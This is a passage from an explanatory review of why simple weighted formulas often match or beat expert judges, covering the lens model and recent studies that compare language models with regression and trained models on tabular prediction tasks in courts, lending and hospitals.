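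People who know a field usually know whether a higher value of a variable should raise or lower the prediction, even if they can't say by how much. For example, they know that more past convictions make rearrest more likely. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that a forecaster mainly has to pick the right variables "and then know how to add". In the Illinois and psychiatric studies, researchers had already picked the variables when they chose which scores to show the judges.

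Even a very crude rule can use this knowledge. Dawes proposed predicting how well a couple gets along by subtracting their rate of fighting from their rate of lovemaking. Among 42 couples, 28 of the 30 happy ones made love at least as often as they argued, and all 12 unhappy ones argued more often than they made love. In a later study of 27 people, the difference correlated .40 with self-rated happiness, though neither rate alone was a significant predictor.

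The same approach settled a dispute over police ammunition in Denver in the 1970s. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should do, and ballistics experts rated bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. The bullet that scored best had more stopping power and a lower risk of injury than the one in use. Dawes adds that all but eight of the bullets were worse overall than some other bullet, and that any sensible weights would have led to one of those eight.

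### Random weights against hiring experts

A judge can choose poor weights or apply weights inconsistently, and *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) separates these two errors. The study used records on 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Supervisors later rated the candidates' job performance.

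Yu and Kuncel combined the seven ratings using random positive weights, either applying the same weights to every candidate or drawing a new set for each one. They repeated each version 10,000 times. The table gives the correlations with job performance, averaged over the runs where the weights were random.

| Sample | Experts | New random weights for each candidate | Same random weights for everyone | Equal weights | Best weights, same cases |
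|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A (231 candidates) | .17 | .09 | .18 | .19 | .25 |
| Company B, 1980s (195) | .16 | .16 | .34 | .33 | .40 |
| Company B, 1990s (421) | .13 | .12 | .24 | .22 | .30 |

At Company B, all 10,000 sets of consistent random weights predicted better than the experts in both samples. At Company A, 77% did. The formulas used only the seven ratings, while the experts could also have drawn on interviews and individual test results.

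Randomly changing the weights from one candidate to the next cut the correlation roughly in half, and the experts at Company B did little better than this. Their overall ratings lost information that was in their own seven ratings, as happened with the pathologists and their biopsy slides. The experts weren't necessarily choosing weights at random, because other mistakes could produce the same correlation.

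The table overstates the advantage of the best weights over equal weights because Yu and Kuncel fitted and tested the best weights on the same candidates. A standard correction puts them at roughly .14, .33 and .25 on new candidates, compared with .19, .33 and .22 for equal weights. An employer with a few hundred past hires would therefore gain little or nothing from fitting the weights.

### When equal weights do badly

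Equal weights depend on each predictor's relationship with the outcome keeping the same direction, whatever the values of the other predictors. Dawes calls this a conditionally monotone relationship. If a drug lowers the risk of death for young patients but raises it for old ones, no single sign is right for the drug, so a plain sum will predict badly whatever its weights.

Milder interactions do little harm. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value entirely from products of size, shape and greyness. Higher values on each feature always raised the total, though, and a plain sum still reached .97. Some curved relationships are also easy to fix. If both very low and very high blood pressure are dangerous, the formula can use the distance from a healthy value as the predictor.

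Measurement error also helps explain why simple sums predict well. If students succeed only when their ability and motivation both exceed certain levels, the best rule with perfect measurements is a cut-off on each. Dawes's 1972 paper shows that as the measurements become noisier, the best boundary between predicted success and failure gets closer to a straight line, which is the boundary a weighted sum produces.

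Useless predictors do more damage. With enough data, regression can give a useless predictor a weight near zero, but a unit-weighted rule counts it in full. Adding one pure-noise predictor to the three in the earlier example lowers the correlation from .44 to .39. Adding three lowers it to .34, and adding nine lowers it to .25. Even a predictor with some validity can do harm. In this example, a fourth predictor that correlates .2 with the others needs a validity of at least .21 to help, so one only as good as the weakest of the original three would do slight harm. A long checklist can therefore be a weak baseline even if every item on it seems relevant.

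The choice of weights matters more when predictors are negatively correlated. If X and Y correlate −.5, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate only .50, and if X and Y correlate −.8, the two scores are uncorrelated. Grades and test scores can be negatively correlated among a university's students if it admits people who are strong in either, because few of them will be weak in both. Suppose that X and Y correlate −.5 and the best weights are .6 for X and .1 for Y. X + Y then correlates .35 with the outcome, while the best-weighted score correlates .56. X alone would correlate .55, but without labelled cases nobody would know to drop Y.

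Finally, a large set of labelled cases favours regression. Einhorn and Hogarth, who published an analysis of unit weights in 1975, did not recommend equal weights when a large sample showed that the true weights differed. Wainer thought equal weights would lose little accuracy even then. Two results support Einhorn and Hogarth. Regression beat equal weights by .12 for the psychiatric patients, and Grove and colleagues found that fitted formulas did better against clinicians than plain sums did.

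How much data fitted weights need to beat equal weights depends on how noisy the outcome is. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) describes an estimate by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal that a portfolio of 50 assets with fitted weights would need about five centuries of data to reliably beat splitting the money equally. Share prices are unusually hard to predict, so most fields need far less data.

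Some methods fall between equal and fully fitted weights. *Psychological AI* describes one for predicting whether defendants will appear in court. It selects a few predictors, fits their weights by regression and then rounds them. The resulting rule is simple enough to use by hand, but building it still requires labelled cases.

### Two predictors against a commercial tool

A formula can also be simple because it uses very few predictors. Dressel and Farid's *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018) found that a linear formula with two features predicted nearly as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The features were age and number of previous convictions, according to *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), an announcement from Dartmouth, their university.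 Dressel and Farid describe COMPAS as using 137 features. Others have questioned whether its predictions use that many, and Dressel and Farid replied, in an email that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that their result holds however many it uses.

The two-feature formula had fitted weights, so it is evidence that a few good predictors can be enough, but not that weights don't matter. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated part of the study on 1,000 cases of the same kind. COMPAS predicted about 65% of them correctly. A logistic regression using five facts, including age, sex and prior offences, predicted about 68% correctly, and members of the public who saw the same five facts predicted about 64% correctly.

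Lin and colleagues also found a limit to very small formulas. For two other sets of offenders, they had ten more facts about each person, such as employment and substance use. The extra facts hardly changed the share of correct yes/no predictions, because few people in these groups had a risk above 50% and the best guess was nearly always "no". But they improved the regression's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks people by risk. In the group where 9% of people returned to prison, the half that the larger regression ranked as riskiest included 80% of those who returned, compared with 74% for the half that the official tool ranked as riskiest.

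A test that counts only correct yes/no predictions can therefore make a rule with few features look as good as one with more. This matters more for an agency that has to choose which people to supervise than for one that needs only a rough yes or no. A language model and a two-feature rule could make the same share of correct predictions but differ in how well they rank people.

### Four predictors against 160 teams

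The Fragile Families Challenge is a much larger test of complex methods. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) asked research teams to predict six outcomes for families when the child was 15, including the child's grades, eviction and a parent's job loss, and 160 teams made valid submissions. The teams had 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected from the child's birth to age 9. They could see the outcomes for half of the families and had to predict the rest.

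The organisers compared the submissions with a regression that used only four predictors, which an expert had chosen. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9.

The best submissions explained about 20% of the variance in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in each of the other four outcomes. The four-predictor regression did only slightly worse than the best submissions and better than many of the others. The best submissions had a small advantage because the organisers picked them using the same families on which they reported the results.

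The sample size helps explain this. The teams had about 2,100 families with known outcomes, or about one for every six variables. The four-predictor regression had more than 500 families per predictor, far more than Dawes's 15 to 20. Machine learning methods can handle many more variables than ordinary regression can, but they still have to find the useful ones.

But overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because 160 teams using many different methods made similar predictions. For every outcome, the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best one was to the actual values. All the teams had trouble predicting the same families, such as those with children whose grades were unusually high or low. The simplest explanation is that the data contained little more information about these outcomes than the four predictors already captured.

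Salganik and colleagues caution that their results cover one set of outcomes in one study, and that other settings may be more predictable. They advise governments to check on their own data whether a complex model beats a simple one, and whether any gain is worth the cost. A language model that sees only the same table is likely to face the same limit on accuracy, however well it reasons. It is more likely to improve the predictions if it can use information that the table leaves out.

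## When can a judge beat a formula, and does the theory apply to language models?

Poor weights and inconsistency can both make a judge less accurate than a formula. To beat the best weighted sum of the facts, a judge has to know something the sum leaves out. Psychologists measure weighting, consistency and this extra knowledge separately with the lens model, which grew out of Egon Brunswik's work in the 1950s. Brunswik pictured a person as viewing an outcome through a lens made of predictors.

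### The lens model equation

The model requires a set of cases with the predictors, the judge's predictions and the outcomes. A researcher fits two regressions to the same predictors, one to reproduce the outcomes and one to reproduce the judge's predictions. The judge's accuracy, measured as the correlation between predictions and outcomes, then equals:

G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

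- Re is the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the predictors. It measures how predictable the outcome is.
- Rs is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. It is 1 if the judge behaves exactly like a weighted sum.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is 1 if the judge's weights are as good as the best ones.
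- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave over. It is positive if the judge's departures from their own usual weights tend to be right.

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) use these definitions in *Determinants of linear judgment*. In one passage of their 2013 meta-analysis, Kuncel and colleagues swap the two terms, linking Rs to poor weights and G to inconsistency, but their diagram has them correct.

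The equation has two terms because each regression splits its target into a weighted sum of the predictors and a remainder uncorrelated with them. The judge's weighted sum can therefore correlate only with the outcome's weighted sum, and the judge's remainder only with the outcome's remainder. The square roots give the sizes of the two remainders.

Suppose Re is .6, Rs is .7, G is .9 and C is 0. The judge's accuracy is .9 × .6 × .7, or about .38. Predicting with the judge's own weighted sum instead would raise Rs to 1 and accuracy to .9 × .6, or .54. The best weights would raise accuracy to .6. So this judge loses .16 through inconsistency and only .06 through poor weights.

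A judge could match the formula by knowing things that the predictors miss. The remainders are .8 and .71, and their product is .57, so each .1 of C adds about .06 to accuracy. C must reach about .28 for the judge to match the weighted sum fitted to the judge's own predictions, and about .39 to match the best formula.

Dawes and colleagues point out that a high G may mean only that the judge has the signs of the weights right, because different weights often produce nearly the same predictions.

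### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

Bootstrapping, as psychologists use the term, means replacing a judge with a model of that judge. Building the model requires no outcome data. Goldberg (1970) tested the method in *Man Versus Model of Man* on 29 psychologists, whose diagnoses of psychiatric patients Dawes later included in his table. For 25 of the 29, the model predicted the diagnosis better than the psychologist did, though the typical gain was small.

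Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days". Tiredness, boredom and distraction add random error to judgments, which can only lower their accuracy. A weighted sum removes this error, but it also removes anything useful the psychologist knew beyond the weights, so it could be more or less accurate than the psychologist. The psychologists did have some such knowledge, with an average C of .08, but by the equation the typical psychologist would have needed about .13 to match the model.

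Goldberg also cross-validated the models. With only 86 patients to build on, they still won 72% of the comparisons.

Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings worked better than modelling a typical psychologist. The average had a correlation of .35, and fitting a weighted sum to it lowered this to .33. Averaging cancels random errors but keeps whatever knowledge the judges share. However, a short actuarial formula reached .44, so a model of a judge is mainly useful when there are no labelled cases.

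Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), reports 249 tasks. The table compares their averages with the worked example and Goldberg's typical psychologist.

| | Worked example | Goldberg's typical psychologist | Karelaia and Hogarth, all tasks | Their 27 tasks with experts |
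|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re (predictability) | .60 | .46 | .79 | .74 |
| Rs (fit to a weighted sum) | .70 | .77 | .80 | .83 |
| G (match of weights) | .90 | .68 | .81 | .68 |
| C (other knowledge) | 0 | .08 | .05 | .17 |
| Accuracy of the judge | .38 | .28 | .55 | .49 |
| Accuracy of the judge's model | .54 | .31 | .64 | .51 |

The last column is the most relevant to a parole board or a hospital. Experts had much more knowledge outside the weighted sum than the average judge did, though no better weights, and that knowledge nearly cancelled the model's advantage. The overall C is low partly because most of the tasks took place in laboratories, where the experimenter often generated the outcomes from the predictors and left nothing else to know. When papers on such tasks gave no value for C, Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero.

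Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy on the same cases used to fit them, which inflates the models' lead, and they say that only a test on new cases can settle the matter. They also did not correct for measurement error. When Kaufmann and colleagues made that correction in their reanalysis, the models' lead increased.

Libby published the best-known exception in 1976. Loan officers looked at financial figures for 60 firms and predicted which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time, slightly more often than statistical models of their judgments, and Libby concluded that bootstrapping had failed. According to Dawes's 1979 paper, Goldberg then noticed that some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions, which work badly in a weighted sum, and rescaled them. After that, 72% of the models beat their loan officers. The performance of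 a model of a judge can therefore depend heavily on how the researcher prepares the predictors. The dispute matters less when choosing a method, because a statistical formula classified 82% of the firms correctly, according to Dawes and colleagues.

### Broken legs, real and imagined

The best argument for keeping a judge is Meehl's example of a professor with a broken leg. A formula predicts that the professor will go to the movies, but a judge who knows about the leg certainly knows better. In the lens model, such knowledge raises C, the correlation between the parts of the judgment and the outcome that linear models of the cues leave unexplained. But people also see exceptions like this where there are none.

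Suppose a formula gives each of 1,000 professors an 84% chance of going to the cinema, but ten of them have a broken leg and will stay at home. Predicting that everyone will go gives about 832 correct predictions. A judge who makes an exception only for the ten broken legs gets about 842 right. Now suppose the judge also predicts that one in ten of the other professors will stay at home, for reasons that have no bearing on whether they go. Only about 16% of those 99 extra exceptions are correct, so the judge's total falls to about 774, which is worse than the formula even though the judge still spots every broken leg. C falls from about .22 to about .06.

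An 84% chance means odds of 5.25 to 1, so a fact justifies an exception only if it is more than 5.25 times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go. A hip cast easily meets this threshold. If looking tired is twice as common among those who stay at home, it lowers the chance from 84% to about 72%, so the best prediction is still that the professor will go.

Dawes and colleagues describe an accidental test of how unusual such facts are. When the psychology department at Oregon began to screen out applicants with low grades and test scores, Dawes secretly passed on to the committee any rejected applicant who seemed to have a particular strength. The committee rated none of them highly enough for a chance of admission. Each had a counterpart above the cut-off with a comparable strength.

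People probably overrate exceptions because they find them after they know the outcome. Once someone has failed, it is easy to find a fact in the file that explains the failure, but nobody looks for the same fact in the files of people who succeeded. Dawes and colleagues argue that explaining outcomes this way gives people a false sense that they could have predicted them. Confidence in one's own knowledge may make the problem worse. In an experiment on predicting baseball awards, people who knew the sport well did worse than people who didn't, apparently because they used a simple rule less often.

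### Language models that vary, and ones that don't

The lens model needs only predictors, predictions and outcomes, so researchers can apply it to a language model without changing the mathematics. However, inconsistency takes more than one form.

A language model with its randomness switched on can give different answers to the same question, much like Goldberg's tired clinician, so averaging several runs should help. If all of the inconsistency in the worked example were random, averaging five independent runs would raise Rs from .7 to about .91 and accuracy from .38 to .49. Averaging more runs would never raise accuracy above .54, because every run uses the same weights.

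With the randomness off, a model can repeat itself perfectly and still have a low Rs, because Rs measures how closely the predictions follow a weighted sum of the predictors. For example, a judge who predicts failure exactly when two warning signs are both present is perfectly repeatable, but if the signs are unrelated and each appears in half of the cases, this judge's Rs is only .82. The lower Rs is no disadvantage if the outcome depends on the combination of signs, because C will be high.

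It is a disadvantage if the model's predictions depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the facts in a file. The model would give the same answer every time it reads a particular file, but irrelevant differences between files would act like random error. Rerunning the same prompt wouldn't remove that error, but rewriting the file in several ways and averaging the answers might.

If a new wording raises every estimate by the same amount, the correlations stay the same, so Rs doesn't fall and only calibration gets worse. One change of wording nearly doubled the number of deaths Qwen3-8B predicted among cancer patients, but that alone doesn't show that Rs is low.

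Asking a model for several estimates in a single answer could avoid the cost of repeated runs. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this approach with more than 32,000 planned calls to several models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. Jhang compared a prompt that asked for a single probability with one that asked for five probabilities with weights, which a program then averaged. Of the 45 tests that Jhang fixed in advance, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one effect exceeded the minimum size that Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was an increase in error.

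A follow-up experiment separately tested the effects of asking for weights and of using them. Asking for the weights raised three measures of error by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points. Using the weights instead of a plain average on the same five estimates changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. So asking for weights seems to have made the estimates worse.

Jhang notes that the five estimates depend on one another because the model writes them in sequence in one answer, so there is good reason not to expect them to work like 29 separate psychologists. The tests used short problems about probability and bias, not case files, so they don't rule out a benefit from independent runs. The tests in *TRIAGE* suggest that this benefit can be expensive.

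### Weights that are steady but wrong

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) used a version of the lens model to compare language models with two organisations. For each organisation, they fitted one regression to its decisions and one to each language model's decisions on the same cases. In place of G, they used the cosine similarity of the two sets of regression weights. This is 1 if the weights have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they tend to point in opposite directions.

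In the first comparison, ten models decided 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases about the right to a fair trial, each described by 45 yes/no features. The court had found a violation in half of them. The similarity between a model's feature weights and the court's ranged from −.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to .84 for GPT-5.4-mini, so even closely related models weighted the features very differently. Models with weights closer to the court's agreed with its rulings more often (a correlation of .85).

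The second comparison used 1,000 German loan applicants, each described by 20 facts such as the size of the loan and the applicant's savings and job. Five language models classified applicants as good or bad risks. On a balanced set of 600, they agreed with the bank 44% to 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A logistic regression fitted to the bank's decisions reached 71.5% under cross-validation.

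The language models were consistent enough that a regression on the 20 facts could predict their decisions with an AUROC between .91 and .94. But the similarity of their weights to the bank's was between −.25 and .06. In lens model terms, they had something like a high Rs and a G near zero. Averaging more runs would not fix that, and neither would replacing the language model with a weighted sum of the facts fitted to its judgments, because G × Re is close to zero when G is.

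Part of the poor agreement came from the models' approval thresholds. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants, which would keep its score near 50% on a balanced set even if it had ranked them well. The low similarity of the weights suggests that it did not rank them well.

Weller and Barkett also put the organisation's weights into the prompt by describing each fact as a strong, moderate or weak indicator. This helped some of the models that had done badly on the court cases, and GPT-5.4-nano's similarity to the court rose by .91. Karelaia and Hogarth similarly found that human judges improved when researchers told them how the predictors relate to the outcome, but not when they only learned the outcomes. On the loans, however, no model's similarity rose above .21, and accuracy stayed near chance. An organisation that knows its weights well enough to describe them in a prompt can calculate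 the weighted sum directly.

Asking a model which facts it relies on is not a substitute for fitting weights to its decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 57% of the loan cases, but this factor had a smaller role in the weights fitted to the models' decisions.

The loan results have three limitations. Weller and Barkett treat the labels as the bank's past decisions, so they measured agreement with the bank, not whether people repaid. The bank's weights also counted an applicant's sex, marital status and foreign-worker status, and many people would want a model to disagree with the bank about those. The five models were mostly small or inexpensive, and stronger models may use better weights.

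### Knowledge that a formula has no place for

Broad knowledge is the best reason to think a language model could beat a formula. Its training text covers medicine, law, finance and much else, so it could recognise many kinds of broken leg. For example, a discharge note might mention that a patient has decided to stop dialysis. A formula without that variable would miss this, but a model trained on medical text could connect it with death within weeks.

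A model's chance of beating a formula depends on the evidence it sees. If both see the same table, C can come only from curves and interactions that a weighted sum can't represent, and these tend to add little. If the model also reads text, C can come from information in the text that nobody has coded. Karelaia and Hogarth's results for people fit this pattern. C averaged .13 in tasks where judges had to find or assess the predictors themselves and .03 where the experimenter supplied them. GPT-5's success with parole transcripts may be another example.

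But a language model can also produce a plausible reason for treating almost any case as an exception. If it acts on those reasons too often, it will make the same mistake as human judges, but faster. Weller and Barkett did not report C, so we can't tell from their study how often the models' exceptions were right.

C can also be high because a language model's training text included the outcomes, a flaw called look-ahead leakage. The language model's predictions will then match the outcomes in ways that no predictor explains, which raises C just as insight would. A high C is therefore evidence of insight only for outcomes that the language model could not have seen.

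### Predictions to check against later evidence

Weller and Barkett did the first half of Goldberg's experiment by fitting a weighted sum to each language model's decisions. They did not score those weighted sums against the bank's decisions, so their study does not establish whether a weighted sum would score better than the language model it was fitted to.

The experiment would be easy to finish. A researcher could have a language model judge several thousand cases without known outcomes, fit a weighted sum of the predictors to its answers, and then score the language model and the weighted sum on a few hundred new cases with known outcomes. The weighted sum should be more accurate if the language model's weights are good but its answers are noisy, and less accurate if the language model has enough useful knowledge beyond the weights. The comparison should also include an equal-weighted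 sum of the same predictors, because the language model may contribute only the sign of each weight.

The theory also predicts that language models judging cases directly from tabular data should seldom beat a formula fitted to enough labelled cases, and should have difficulty beating even equal weights if someone has chosen good predictors. Averaging independent runs should help most where answers vary most between runs, but should not help a model that gives the predictors the wrong weights. Any lead over formulas should be largest where the model reads text that the formula can't use, and should shrink when someone turns that text into predictors. A lead that comes from leakage should disappear on events that happened after the model's training ended.

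## Do language models beat simple models when the evidence is a table?

With hundreds of labelled cases to learn from, trained models have usually predicted outcomes from tables better than language models have. With fewer than about 50 cases, language models have often done better. But these comparisons rarely include an equal-weighted sum or a bedside score, which also need no labelled cases.

### Tables without column names

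In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested whether a language model can learn a pattern from a table in its prompt. They sent Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a single message containing some rows with known outcomes and other rows to classify. Claude had to answer in one pass without tools, so it could not write code to fit a regression. The columns had numbers instead of names, so Claude could not know what each one measured.

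Garnelo and Czarnecki started with 19 tables, some of which appear in many textbooks, so Claude might have learned the outcomes during training. To check, they removed every labelled row of one class from the prompt and asked Claude to classify rows from that class. A method that learns only from the prompt gets all of these wrong, because it has no examples of the missing class. Claude got almost all of them right on two datasets, about breast tumours and iris flowers, and many of them right on two others. They dropped those four datasets because of this look-ahead leakage, and four more because no classical method could beat always choosing the most common class.

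On the remaining 11 tables, Claude had between 120 and about 550 labelled rows to learn from. The comparison included eight classical methods, among them logistic regression, several methods built from decision trees, and nearest neighbours, which copies the class of the most similar labelled rows. Claude classified 64% of the rows correctly and averaged .42 on a scale where 0 means always choosing the most common class and 1 means matching the best classical method.

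Garnelo and Czarnecki then tested five possible reasons for this.

| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The classes overlap too much | Move the classes apart in five steps | Claude improved least, and was still far behind when the classes no longer overlapped |
| Plain text hides the columns | Add a column that contains the answer | Claude found and copied it in tables with up to 60 columns |
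| Long numbers are hard to read | Round to 1, 4 or 8 decimal places | No change |
| There are too many rows to classify at once | Send the rows in halves or quarters | Almost no change (.42, .41 and .41) |
| There are too many columns | Vary the number of columns | Claude got worse as columns were added |

The last test replaced each table's columns with random mixtures, each a sum of all the original columns with random weights. The number of mixtures ranged from one up to the original number of columns, and every method was given the same mixtures. More mixtures preserve more of the original information, so a good learner should improve or at least stay level as they are added, and all eight classical methods did. Claude's score fell by about .009 for each added column, or roughly .27 between 2 and 32 columns if the trend is a straight line. With 16 or more columns, it did no better on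 most tables than always choosing the most common class.

The larger tables might also have differed from the smaller ones in ways other than size. Garnelo and Czarnecki therefore repeated the test on 20 artificial datasets with two columns each, spreading the same information over 4 to 64 columns. Claude's accuracy still fell quickly as the number of columns grew, while the classical methods stayed level or improved. The finding holds across 31 datasets, 22 of them artificial.

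On tables with two columns, Claude predicted well and agreed with nearest neighbours on 91% of points. On the larger tables, the closest match among 252 versions of classical methods agreed with Claude on only 64.8% of predictions. When Garnelo and Czarnecki asked Claude for the rule behind its predictions on the two-column datasets, the rule it gave didn't fit the data in 14 of 20 cases, including four in which its predictions were largely right. A user therefore can't check the predictions by checking the rule.

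These results concern learning from numbers, which is only part of judging a case. A random mixture of age, income and blood pressure has no meaning, so Claude could not use its knowledge of the world. Nobody could have built a unit-weighted rule either, because that requires knowing the expected sign of each column. The main tests used one model, and later ones may do better. Garnelo and Czarnecki have also developed Nexus, a rival model built for tables, which gives them an interest in the result. But their practical point about size is hard to dispute. They estimate that a table with 100,000 rows and 20 columns would take about 16 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), many times what Claude could take in at once.

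### Hospital records

Hospital tables have named columns, so a language model can use its medical knowledge. *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on records from two American hospitals. OpenAI has since replaced both models several times, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

Brown and colleagues had language models predict outcomes for 1,500 patients from each of two hospitals. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the models predicted whether a patient would go home within 24 hours, using a few facts such as age and insurance type, plus 15 measures from logs of activity in the electronic record. At a Boston hospital, they predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, using predictors that included age, vital signs on arrival and earlier hospital stays. The study compared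 them with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Brown and colleagues fitted the trees to local records and tested them by cross-validation.

| Method | Discharge, AUROC | Discharge, Brier score | Intensive care, AUROC | Intensive care, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | .537 | .384 | .517 | .060 |
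| GPT-4, zero-shot | .629 | .251 | .602 | .219 |
| GPT-4 with five similar patients | .638 | .246 | .610 | .152 |
| Boosted trees | .847 | .134 | .894 | .042 |

The trees beat the language models by a wide margin on both outcomes. GPT-4's Brier score for discharge was about .25, which a forecaster would get by always predicting 50%. GPT-3.5's Brier score for intensive care was low, at .060, but its AUROC shows that it could barely distinguish patients who had the outcome from those who didn't. A method that can't rank patients can't score below p × (1 − p), where p is the share of patients with the outcome. So p must have been about 6% or less, and low estimates for nearly everyone were enough for a low score.

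Some design choices favoured the trees. Brown and colleagues chose the 15 log measures because they mattered most to trees of the same kind, and a language model can't know what a pattern of record activity means in one hospital. They also replaced missing numbers with −1, which trees can learn to treat as missing but a language model may read as a real value. These choices probably don't explain a gap of .2 to .3 in AUROC. The comparison included no logistic regression or bedside score, so it can't show whether GPT-4 would have beaten a simple rule. *ClinicRealm*, a later benchmark that covers clinical notes as well as tables, disputes the assumption that language models generally do worse than locally trained models.

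A newer model came much closer to the trees. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.3 Instant 18 facts about each of 435 intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain and asked for the probability that each would die in hospital. They compared its predictions with those of boosted trees they had fitted earlier to 1,016 other patients from the same hospitals. The trees reached an AUROC of .913. GPT-5.3 reached .874 with no labelled cases, which might be good enough for a hospital with no past data. Its AUROC fell to between .861 and .868 when the prompt added example patients, instructions to reason step by step, or both.

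The language model's stated probabilities of death were too high to use as they were, though. Only 19.7% of the patients died, but at the usual cut-off of 0.5 the model predicted death for about 54% with the zero-shot prompt and about 69% with the prompt that included examples, probably because all the example patients had died. The zero-shot predictions were right for 64% of patients, while predicting survival for everyone would have been right for 80%. The cut-off that best balanced missed deaths against false alarms was 0.86 for the zero-shot prompt and 0.16 for the trees.

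Kuo and colleagues also asked GPT-5.3 to rank the 18 predictors by importance. It ranked patients' ability to move on command or in response to pain near the top, while the trees gave this very little weight. GPT-5.3 may still have been right, because this motor rating is one of three parts of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, and the parts tend to rise and fall together. Trees can therefore rely on one part and nearly ignore another without losing much accuracy, just as a weighted sum can give nearly the same predictions with very different weights.

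Doctors routinely add the three parts into a single total, and the table included all three. That total is a ready-made simple rule, but Kuo and colleagues used neither it nor logistic regression as a baseline.

*A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (Liu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with boosted trees and logistic regression at predicting which patients who left an emergency department would return within nine days and need admission. About 1% did. At Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had an AUROC of .746, compared with .723 for boosted trees and .691 for logistic regression. At Vanderbilt, GPT-5 mini scored higher than boosted trees (.789 against .720) but slightly lower than logistic regression (.799).

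At Vanderbilt, GPT-5 mini scored .069 higher than the trees but no higher than the best simple method, so testing only the trees would have made it appear to add value. Only 106 patients there had the outcome, which may be why the simpler trained model did better, and none of these gaps was statistically significant. The language models read summaries of the clinical notes as well as the table. Logistic regression did about as well without the notes, and Liu and colleagues could fit and run it in under three minutes on an ordinary processor. The best Gemini method used about 17,600 tokens per visit.

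### Stated risks and real risks

Much of the early evidence on calibration comes from folktexts, a software package that turns table rows into questions and reads off the probability a model gives to each answer. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) used it to test 17 models in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*. Base models, which are trained only to continue text, gave probabilities that were too cautious. Models trained further to follow instructions were overconfident, giving probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

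This pattern has exceptions. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-trained versions on a different task, working out what a user wants. Calibration was worse after instruction training in five pairs and better in three, and in two of those three the error fell by more than half.

Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, used folktexts to test two versions of GPT-4o and two smaller models, all older than today's, on 31 public datasets about subjects such as health, income, credit and taxi rides. Many models seemed wrong about the general level of risk rather than overconfident. On many datasets, their probabilities were either too high or too low across the whole range. For example, GPT-4o predicted diabetes from lifestyle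 facts with an AUROC of .72, but its stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 54 percentage points.

An organisation could correct some of that error without individual labelled cases. If a hospital knows that 20% of such patients die, and the model's estimates average 60%, the hospital can lower all the estimates until they average 20%. That would not improve a poor AUROC or correct errors in the spread of the estimates, such as probabilities that are all close to 0 or 1.

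### Ten, twenty or fifty labelled patients

Rare diseases and new clinics provide few past cases. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, tested whether language models help most in this situation. They used three clinical datasets:

- 1,205 emergency patients with sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), 20 predictors, and death within 30 days as the outcome
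- 462 patients with stomach cancer, 8 predictors, and spread to the lymph nodes as the outcome
- 584 patients with acute leukaemia, 10 predictors, and one of two subtypes as the outcome

The models were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024. All three datasets came out after the models' training data ended, which rules out the leakage that Garnelo and Czarnecki found with older tables. Each prompt contained 10, 20 or 50 labelled patients and one new patient. Bigan and Dufour tested the predictions on 400 other patients and repeated the procedure with nine different groups of labelled patients.

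They also fitted five other methods to the same labelled patients: logistic regression, two methods based on decision trees, and TabPFN and TabICL, two neural networks trained in advance on artificial tables.

With 10 labelled patients, the language models' AUROC was between .78 and .94, depending on the dataset, which was as good as the trained methods' AUROC with 50. The language models' lead was statistically significant with 10 and 20 patients for sepsis and stomach cancer, and with 10 for leukaemia. Their accuracy also depended much less on which labelled patients they were given.

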